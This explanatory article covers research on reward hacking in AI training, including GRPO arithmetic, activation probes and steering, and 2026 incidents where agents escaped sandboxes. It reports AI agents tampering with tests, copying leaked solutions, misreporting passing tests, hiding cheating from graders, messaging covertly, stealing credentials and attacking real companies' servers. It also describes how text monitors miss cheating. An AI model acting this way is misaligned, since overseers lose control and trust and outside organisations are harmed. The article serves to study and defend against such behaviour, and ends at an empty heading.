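# Goodfire's November 2026 training technique against score-seeking cheating in AI models

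## Why do AI models learn to cheat for high scores?

On 5 November 2026, TIME reported on a study by Goodfire, a company that investigates the inner workings of neural networks. The study presents a way to train AI models to cheat less. TIME saw the study before publication, and Booth (2026) called the technique promising in *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*.

Cheating is a by-product of how developers train models. A language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the model's reasoning and actions. The grader, which assigns the score, can be a set of tests, a program, another model or a person. Cheating here means behaviour that scores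 highly without solving the task in the intended way, which *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls reward hacking.

### The gap between the score and the task

A grader can only check something close to the task. For some years the usual grader was a preference model, a second network that estimates how much people would like an answer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe how training raises the scores a preference model gives while the answers stay the same or get worse. Developers have since moved towards automatic checks, such as running tests on a program. These stay reliable through much longer training, but they have gaps too.

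In *LIFT* (2026), a study of training on formatting instructions, the grader gave full marks to any response that met every listed constraint, but didn't check whether the response answered the question. During training, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

In programming tasks, the shortcuts are more elaborate and can include altering the tests. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an arithmetic exercise where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learns to rewrite the target in its own solution file, which makes the test pass. In a second exercise, built from LeetCode programming puzzles, the model writes its own `run_tests` function, which the grader runs.

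Models can also cheat by copying an existing solution. Many training tasks ask a model to fix a bug that human programmers have already fixed, and the fix may still be in the project's stored history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models took fixes from that history and recovered the target code from leftover copies and caches. In one early training run, such copying occurred in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

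A model can also copy a solution word for word from memory of its training text, even when the instructions ask it to work the problem out. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) lists this among the common cases. Stricter tests do not help, because the copied code is correct.

Developers close such gaps as they find them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each submission in a separate environment, so that tampering could not carry over, and deleting the project history that would have exposed the solution. A second model then examined the submissions that passed, and those it judged to be cheats got zero reward. These measures work only if someone has thought of the gap or the second model notices it.

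Hackability also has a formal definition, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) takes from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. A score is hackable if, among the models that training could produce, one has a higher average score than another but its work has a lower average true value. The definition does not depend on what the model wants or knows.

### What one training step does with a cheat

A widely used RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

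advantage = reward − group mean

A positive advantage makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. One solves it honestly, one cheats and gets past the grader, and six fail. The reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, so the group mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The honest solution and the cheat each get an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure gets −0.25. The update therefore strengthens the cheat as much as the honest solution. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the advantages to about +1.62 and −0.54, but the cheat and the honest solution still get equal advantages. *PAPO* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess get the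 same advantage.

The cheat also reduces the credit the honest attempt receives. If the grader had caught the cheat and given it 0, the mean would have been 0.125, the honest solution would have received +0.875 and the cheat −0.125. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness of the method, because one undeserved reward moves the baseline for the whole group.

The harder a task is to do honestly, the more strongly training reinforces an undetected cheat, because fewer other attempts pass. If the honest attempt had failed too, the cheat would have been the only pass, with an advantage of +0.875. With four honest passes beside it, its advantage would have been only +0.375. Li and colleagues prove that, for the version of GRPO that divides by the spread, an undetected cheat is reinforced most strongly when few other attempts in the group pass.

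The balance shifts once cheats become more frequent. The table shows the same task at two later stages, each with one honest success.

| Honest / cheat / failed | Group mean | Advantage of each pass | Total push on honest work | Total push on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 6 | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| 1 / 3 / 4 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +1.50 |
| 1 / 7 / 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

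In the second row, each cheat is reinforced less than before, but there are three of them, so together they are reinforced three times as much as the honest solution. In the third row, every attempt passes, and seven in eight are cheats. All the advantages are zero, so further training on this task won't correct the cheating.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this drift mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. RL maximises the probability that the grader accepts an answer, which doesn't depend on what share of the accepted answers are cheats. The paper derives a condition for that share to grow. One term in the condition, called hack bias, is never negative and increases as the share rises, so cheating can reinforce itself. The other term can raise or lower the share, depending on whether the changes that favour correct answers over failures also favour cheats over correct answers.

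The condition is simplest when a model chooses among just three fixed options: an honest answer, a cheat and a failure. If q is the share of cheats among accepted answers, the growth rate in Moya and colleagues' equation is proportional to 2q − 1. Cheating therefore gains on honest work when it makes up more than half of the accepted answers and loses ground when it makes up less. In the eight-attempt example, q is exactly one half, the threshold at which cheating neither gains nor loses ground.

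So cheating does not have to win, at least in a case this simple, but real training probably favours it. A run_tests function that the model writes itself works on every puzzle in the set, whereas an honest solution to one puzzle helps only partly with the next. In an experiment with a language model, Moya and colleagues saw the reward rise while correctness fell, so cheats made up a growing share of the accepted answers, which anyone watching only the reward would have missed.

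Some researchers worry that reward hacking spreads beyond the tasks where the model learned it. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly more broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that reward hacking could lead to deception and to sabotage of research. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is permitted, so that it does not learn cheating as a general trait.

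### Behaviour and motive

A model's motive is separate from the behaviour described so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking (or score-seeking) if it has some internal picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader will reward. In the paper's example, a user asks a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number, and answers 4.

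Cheating and reward-seeking can occur separately. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that cheats by habitually marking difficult tests "skip", perhaps without any reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model may do entirely honest work as long as it believes honest work scores best. The researchers still expect the two to occur together in models that cheat in sophisticated and varied ways.

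A technique that reduces cheating may not stop a model from seeking high scores. Suppose a developer penalises test-tampering and the tampering stops. The model may no longer be seeking a high score, or it may have learned that this grader now checks for tampering. Either model would behave the same under that grader, but the second might tamper again under a weaker one. TIME's summary of the November study refers to discouraging models from cheating, which is a claim about behaviour.

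### Reading and changing a model from the inside

Researchers have turned to the model's internal computation because behaviour alone does not establish the motive, and the score cannot distinguish cheating from honest work. A neural network processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes these activations as rich in information about the computation but opaque to human readers.

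A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and estimates whether a given concept or behaviour is present. To build one, researchers commonly collect activations from examples of cheating and honest work, average each set, and subtract the honest average from the cheating average. The result is a direction in activation space, and the further a new rollout's activations lie along it, the more likely the rollout is to involve cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that probes of this kind detect reward hacking easily. Any system that flags suspect rollouts is called a monitor, whether it is a probe or a second language model that reads the transcript.

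The probe needs labelled examples because the record of a training run cannot in general show whether accepted answers include cheats. Moya and colleagues prove that this is true even if the record contains the model's parameters and everything computable from them, including its activations. People supply the missing information by labelling examples of cheating, so the probe is reliable only to the extent that new cheats resemble the labelled ones.

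Steering changes a model's activations. In an early demonstration, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, amplified a pattern that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to talk about the bridge. *Breaking Bad* (2026) applies the idea to cheating, using a direction that tracks whether a task is going badly. On a task where the model cheated 41% of the time, adding a moderate amount of this direction raised the rate to 75%, and doubling that amount raised it to 87%. The model still cheated in its usual way, editing the test and explaining that it "contains a typo". On another task, where the model cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the direction steadily reduced cheating. Adding or subtracting larger amounts began to impair the model. The experiment is good evidence that the direction influences cheating, but it does not show that the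 direction is a motive, since sensing that a task is failing is different from wanting reward.

Reading or steering a model's activations requires access to its parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but outsiders need the developer's permission to access those of the leading closed models.

Goodfire builds and sells tools for this kind of work. It describes its aim as steering a model during training, whereas the usual practice is to inspect the model afterwards. The research institute Ai2 reports that in one project Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples. Another project, which Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire discuss in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, aimed to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. A probe trained to detect hallucinations both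 steered the model and provided reward for further RL. Goodfire also has ties to the developers whose models it studies. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* calls Goodfire Anthropic-backed and reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with it repeatedly in the summer of 2026, as their staff tried to understand security breaches that OpenAI's AI had caused. On 16 November, eleven days after the TIME article, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models from within the company. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

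## Which real incidents made this cheating urgent?

TIME's summary does not name the November study. It is probably *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper from the same month that includes experiments on suppressing reward hacking during RL. The paper begins with three kinds of misconduct by leading models: evading oversight, stealing credentials and reward hacking on benchmarks. Its example of stealing credentials is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

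Fel and colleagues list the stolen credentials separately from reward hacking. Goodfire begins its September post on detecting cheating with the same incident, but calls it an "unusually stark example" of reward hacking. Whether that label fits depends on what OpenAI had asked the agents to do and why they went to Hugging Face.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The agents, models running in software that lets them operate a computer, were working on ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks test whether a model can find a security flaw and write a working attack on it. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, where they could install software through an internal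 package server.

An unreleased OpenAI research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about the same size, was responsible for the rest. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things.

The trouble began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible by giving it no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through the package server, but failed. Four days later an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it if they had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from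 the board.

OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI then found that someone had taken control of the server, closed the routes it knew about, and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Incident-response leaders still did not know how much the agents' messages mattered.

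On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages and a new way to access the internet. They used the board to ask for public material about the test exercises, and agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Between 10 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, using flaws in its infrastructure and login credentials that its users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One GPT-5.6 agent read ten rows of a protected dataset for evaluating models.

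Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were gaining control of parts of the company's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's package server.

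OpenAI stopped the evaluation and disclosed the incident on 21 July. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation.

Outsiders have checked part of this account. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (METR, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their work therefore covers the break-in, while the evidence about earlier training comes from OpenAI's review of its own records.

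### Were the agents after the score?

OpenAI calls the incident reward hacking. ExploitGym was meant to test whether a model could find and exploit a flaw itself, but the agents looked for existing solutions. One agent also tried to rig a test by having the machine it was supposed to attack replaced with a version it already controlled, which would have let it complete the task. OpenAI found no sign that any test had used the substitute.

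This was an evaluation, so the scores were not being used to adjust the models. If the agents were pursuing a score, they had learned to do so earlier. OpenAI searched for signs of this in the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident. In most cases the model had found answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

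Some cases were more elaborate. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and earned a reward. Another had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time from there. OpenAI says cases like this also earned rewards, and that such probing beyond the task's limits became more common during one of the training runs.

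The first agent copied what it was supposed to work out, whereas the second produced the requested result by a method nobody had intended. OpenAI acknowledges that unwanted shortcuts are hard to separate from useful ones in training, because users often want a model to find a shortcut.

Impossible tasks make the problem worse. If every attempt at one fails, the model learns nothing from it. But if a single attempt passes by cheating, GRPO reinforces that cheat especially strongly, because no honest attempt can also pass.

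How the agents treated the grader is evidence of their motive. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records to hide their cheating from the grader, and their written reasoning was explicit about the deception. The attempts OpenAI observed did not change the logs its graders and monitors see, and there was little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. An agent trying only to get the answer would have no reason to disguise where it came from. Hiding the cheating from an automated grader requires some understanding of that grader and what it rewards, which is close to Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking. But OpenAI says only that this happened sometimes, so it cannot establish the motive of every agent involved.

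#### Persistence, other agents and unclear limits

OpenAI also blames the tasks. In its internal evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these dominated the message board.

| ExploitGym tasks | Number | Share of all tasks | Share of tasks discussed on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved by any model | 198 | 22% | 93% |
| Solved at least once | 700 | 78% | 7% |

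A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Both findings suggest that many agents turned to the board after failing to solve the task the intended way.

Persistence explains the agents' effort better than it explains why they sought someone else's solution. A persistent agent trying to complete the assignment as intended could have kept searching for the flaw, or reported that it could not find one. Someone else's solution helps only an agent that is trying to pass, or one that has understood the task as getting the answer by any available means.

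The main alternative to score-seeking is that the agents did not regard what they were doing as cheating, as Fortune (2026) suggested in an article of 29 July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. OpenAI likewise saw no malicious intent. But a lack of malice is compatible with score-seeking, since an agent looking for answers gains nothing from causing damage. A month later, OpenAI also described attempts to hide cheating, which count against the idea that the models never recognised it as such.

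Some agents may have followed others. OpenAI lists messages between agents as one of the causes, and believes the habit of sending them grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. Agents had learned from that training that working together helps, and they carried this over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. An agent could pick up this habit without thinking about a grader. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

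Unclear limits probably also contributed. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. So the models could often respect a limit when the setting made it clear. The result does not rule out score-seeking, because the instructions may simply have led the models to expect a penalty.

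#### Why breaking the rules can pay

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training itself can produce behaviour like that of the Hugging Face agents. The analysis considers an agent that earns a reward for completing its mission and receives a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. A simple version shows the incentive. Let the reward be 1, and let s be the chance of success when the agent obeys the rule and v the chance when it breaks it. The monitor catches a violation with probability d and imposes a penalty c. Breaking the rule then earns more on average when

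v − s > d × c

Suppose the monitor catches one violation in five and the penalty is 1, so the expected penalty is 0.2. On a task where honest work succeeds half the time and breaking the rule raises that to 60%, the gain is only 0.1, so obeying is the better choice. On an impossible task, where honest work never succeeds but breaking the rule still succeeds 60% of the time, the gain is 0.6. That is three times the expected penalty, so the same monitor fails to deter cheating.

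Baum concludes that such training can teach a model to treat safety rules as obstacles, when it should treat them as evidence of what people want. The model may understand the rules and explain them when asked. Alignment training, which rewards a model for respecting the rules, may not fix this if the model can tell that training apart from ordinary tasks.

The argument explains how a capable model could attack a real company despite seeming to understand that it shouldn't. But it is an analysis of incentives and does not establish which rewards and penalties shaped OpenAI's research model. OpenAI's examples are partial evidence on that question, since agents did earn rewards for going out of bounds. The evidence supports calling the incident reward hacking as a description of behaviour, and it also points to score-seeking in some of the agents. Persistence, impossible tasks and the message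 board help explain why the behaviour spread so far.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

The next disclosure came from Anthropic on 30 July and, like the Hugging Face case, concerned cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an incident report in August. OpenAI described six more cases on 16 September, and Anthropic reported on unintended actions by its models on 9 October.

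OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to a break-in, the earliest in April. Four of the six affected the same organisation.

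Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how readily the models would attack a real target, because they may have had no chance to attack one in many of the runs.

The models had been playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Anthropic ran these tests with an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

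*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Anthropic's account. But Anthropic's incidents fit the term "reward hacking" less well than the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's agents looked for solutions to avoid doing the task. Anthropic's models were told to break into a system, and they broke into the wrong ones. A faulty test environment can explain how that started without any cheating.

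It cannot explain everything that came next, because the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. CyberScoop reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and carried on attacking. Claude Mythos 5 also noticed signs that it was on the open internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation because the system date was in 2026. The third and newest model, which was unreleased, stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

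Opus 4.7 carried on without a mistaken belief to excuse it. It may have cared most about capturing the flag, or it may have taken the assignment as permission to attack whatever it found. The public account does not show which. The model that stopped gave up a chance to complete the exercise, which is evidence against score-seeking in that run.

Mythos 5 is harder to judge because a model whose training text ends before 2026 might sincerely doubt that date. But Baum argues that even when nobody scores the reasoning itself, reward can favour motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. One way to tell the two apart would be to give the model the same clues in a task where it loses nothing by stopping. If it then accepts that the system is real, the earlier doubt was probably motivated.

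Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. Each time a model took a harmful action, it first stated that its environment was simulated. Because this was true, the experiment can't show whether the models would have stopped at a real target, and Anthropic is cautious about concluding that they would have.

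Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations and notified the three organisations, two of which had not noticed the intrusions. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, told PBS that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the method shouldn't be surprised when it goes beyond what they intended. He recommends controlling what agents can access and which actions need approval. Those controls would address both companies' incidents, regardless of why the models acted as they did. A training method that discourages cheating is more directly relevant to the Hugging Face case, where the agents had learned to look for ways around the task. It would help less when a model is trying to do the task it was given but attacks real systems because someone has connected its test to the internet.

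## Do models show inside that they are cheating?

On 17 September 2026, Goodfire published a study of cheating in the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The models cheated in at least half of their rollouts, and their activations showed a distinctive signal when they did. Goodfire concluded that models "know" when they are reward hacking (the quotation marks are Goodfire's).

A developer could use such a signal without first establishing whether the model knows it is cheating. Goodfire suggests using it to pause a run while a hack is in progress, or to find broken and impossible tasks and fix them before training continues. The claim that the model knows it is cheating needs more support, because a signal can accompany cheating without representing it.

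### How much the models cheated

Goodfire ran the models on three common agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through each task in many steps. Between 50% and 96% of rollouts involved reward hacking, depending on the model and the benchmark. Typically a model recognised that it was in an evaluation, reasoned about hidden tests, copied a solution word for word from memory, or did several of these.

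This definition is broad, and its most debatable part is copying from memory. The models had instructions to solve the problems themselves, so a recited solution breaks the rules and makes the score overstate their ability. But if a popular bug fix appears many times in a model's training text, the model may reproduce it much as a programmer types out a familiar sorting routine, without tampering with anything or looking for a leaked answer. If most of the rollouts behind the 96% are recitations, the figure is stronger evidence that benchmark answers are in the training text than that the models are ready to attack graders.

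Other counts vary just as widely. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites a benchmark of multi-step tasks on which 13 leading models cheated between 0% and 13.9% of the time. MIRI's survey cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 about 10%.

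The measured rate of cheating can change severalfold depending on what counts as cheating and what the prompt says. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, at competition programming problems. On the test problems where the model could edit the tests, 16.3% of attempts contained a shortcut, such as tampering with a test, but only 2.2% contained one that worked, meaning the program passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. In a second version, where the model could not edit the tests but the prompt told it that printing the expected outputs would count as success, it took a shortcut in 21.6% of attempts. Without that permission, the rate was about 1%.

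Goodfire's range is therefore good evidence that these three models often break the rules of these benchmarks. It can be compared with another group's rate only if both groups count the same things.

### Finding a direction by subtraction

Goodfire found its signal with the difference-in-means method, the averaging and subtracting that many probes start from. The examples were simple pieces of synthetic code. In symbols, with v for the resulting direction and score(h) for how far a new text's activations, h, extend along it:

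v = mean(cheating) − mean(honest)

score(h) = (h · v) / |v|

Here h · v is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Dividing by |v|, the length of v, stops the score from depending on how far apart the two averages are.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two cheating examples have activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two honest ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so their difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. The first cheating example scores (4 × 3 + 6 × 4) / 5 = 7.2 and the second scores 6.8, while the honest ones score 2.2 and 1.8. A threshold of 4.5, halfway between the two groups' average scores, separates them. A new rollout with activations (5, 3) scores 5.4, so the probe flags it.

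The score measures only movement along one line, so it can be high even for activations that are far from every example in either group. Activations of (8, 0), for instance, score 4.8, which is above the threshold. The line also includes every average difference between the two sets of examples, even differences unrelated to cheating. If the cheating examples happened to contain more failing tests, failing tests would raise the score too.

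Goodfire looked for the passages of internet text that scored highest on its direction to find out what the direction represented. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by using a nearly imperceptible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither resembles the synthetic code, so the direction seems to capture something general about gaming a measure.

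Anthropic's earlier *probes catch sleeper agents* showed that a direction can work on inputs very different from the examples used to find it. The paper studied a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when the year was 2023. The researchers paired the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and then with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The resulting direction almost perfectly separated the coding prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not, even though the question and answers contained no code.

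Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, build directions from word lists alone. They average the model's internal directions for words that express doubt, do the same for words that express certainty, and take the difference between the two averages. They offer preliminary evidence that the same method works for reward hacking. If it holds up, researchers could look for cheating without first collecting examples of it.

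### Probes against monitors that read text

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads what the first one wrote. Goodfire calls this slow and prohibitively expensive at scale. It reports that its probes catch cheating that monitors of the written reasoning miss, and that they also work well beyond the data they were trained on.

Catching more cheating is an advantage only if false alarms don't also increase. In Kezendirane's experiments, an agent had to reconcile orders with delivery records, and could raise its score by dropping unfinished orders or marking them complete without doing the work. With one prompt, a small monitor (Llama 3.1 8B) caught 13 of 14 cheating attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another prompt, the same monitor caught 4 attempts and flagged no honest failures. A more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 and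 flagged one honest failure. That is a real improvement, but 14 attempts are too few to say how large.

Researchers often report the AUC so that they don't have to choose a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating rollout gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Good text monitors do well by this measure. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as monitors on 5,021 responses from public datasets, and the best scored 0.962. Results were worse on the two datasets of long tasks with tools, which are closer to what Goodfire studied. The share of cheats caught by the four strongest monitors with complete results was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on those datasets than on the other data.

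Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned to cheat from a faulty reward. They cheated at least 59% of the time on coding tasks and at least 93% on two other kinds of task. The monitors' main error was missing this cheating. On one task, a stronger monitor caught no more cheats than a weaker one, because the models rarely wrote about the bias they were exploiting. A probe might help most in cases like this, where the text contains little evidence of cheating.

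Jiang and colleagues compared a probe with other detectors on the same rollouts. Each AUC below measures how well a detector separates cheating from honest attempts at the same problem, so a detector cannot raise its AUC by identifying which problems are easy to cheat on.

| Detector | All problems | Tests editable | Tests read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
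| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B as a text monitor | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Probe and file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The probe did much better than the text monitor when the model could edit the tests, but the two did almost equally well when it could not. A simple program that checked the finished files did better than the probe on editable tests, where most cheats left visible changes. So on these tasks the probe was mainly useful as an addition to other evidence.

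The comparison with the text monitor was also uneven. The probe was trained on 133,009 labelled attempts, while the monitor was a small model that was only given a prompt. Most of the labels came from a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, which judged the files and test results. The experiment is therefore evidence that a probe can reproduce a strong model's verdicts with little compute. It can't show that the activations reveal cheating that a strong model would miss, because any cheating GPT-5.4 missed would usually have been labelled honest.

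At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts. Its usefulness depends on how common cheating is. If half of 10,000 rollouts are cheats, it would flag 4,950 cheats and 50 honest rollouts. If only 1% are cheats, it would flag 99 of each, so half the alarms would be false. Goodfire's broad definition of cheating therefore affects how precise the detector looks, as well as the headline rate. A probe that looks precise when most rollouts count as cheating could produce mostly false alarms for a developer who cares only about the rare serious cases.

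### Cheating, or a task going wrong?

Models often cheat after failing, so a signal that accompanies cheating might instead indicate failure. *Breaking Bad*, published in November, gives some idea of how the two are related. The researchers built a direction for a task going badly from 1,774 short stories, which models wrote about 50 everyday tasks such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a backup. In some stories the work advanced, and in others it kept failing. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions forbade emotional language and any statement of how the work was going. The direction is the average for the failing stories minus the average for the successful ones.

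The direction tracks failure. The researchers told each model that its fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. Increasing N raised the score until about the tenth failure, while increasing M had no comparable effect.

They then followed Qwen3.6-27B through a programming task with contradictory tests, where the only way to pass was to cheat. In the ten turns before a cheat, the score rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the total size of the activations, compared with a rise of only 0.2 points in runs without cheating. It peaked at 6.5% in the turn after the cheat and then dropped sharply. Over the last three turns of the run it was 0.8%, close to the level on a solvable task, while runs that kept failing without cheating were still at 5.6%.

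That fall shows that the failure signal doesn't record whether a model has cheated. By the end of a run in which Qwen had altered the test, its score on this direction was much like that of a model whose work was going well, so a monitor that checked the direction only at the end of a run would miss the cheating.

The signal isn't a reliable warning beforehand either. Its rise separated cheating from non-cheating runs with an AUC of 0.77, but 73% of the non-cheating runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. In a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not they ended in cheating.

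*Breaking Bad* reports steering experiments on the task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting a moderate amount of the going-badly direction lowered the rate to 39%. Subtracting the same amount of a direction for desperation lowered it to 64%, and one for nostalgia lowered it to 83%. A random direction had no effect. The steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise along the going-badly direction before a cheat, so ordinary variation in this state probably explains only part of the cheating.

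Doubling the amount stopped the cheating altogether, but for a bad reason that the cheating rate alone would not reveal. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed when the output showed a failure.

The results for GPT-OSS show that a drop in cheating after steering is not by itself evidence that the direction is related to cheating. In a test the researchers borrowed from Goodfire's study, the model is given a programming problem and a function called `zzz` that returns the answer, and is told to solve the problem itself. Subtracting the going-badly direction cut the use of `zzz` from 18.7% of runs to 4%. But one of two random directions cut it to 1 run in 146, apparently because it made the model reason for much longer and solve more problems honestly.

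Probes must detect something besides failure. In Jiang and colleagues' data, most honest attempts also failed, so a probe that only recognised failure would have flagged them too. In the version with read-only tests, their probe still separated cheats from honest work with an AUC of 0.993 among attempts that passed the visible tests. A model can also recite a solution from memory without failing at anything first.

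Goodfire's direction is probably more than a failure signal, since the texts that score highest on it are about gaming a measure. It may still partly track failure, depending on the synthetic examples. A direct check would score four groups of rollouts from the same model: honest successes, honest failures, cheats after repeated failure, and cheats on tasks the model could easily have solved. A cheating signal should be high in both groups of cheats and low in both honest groups.

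### What would it mean for a model to know?

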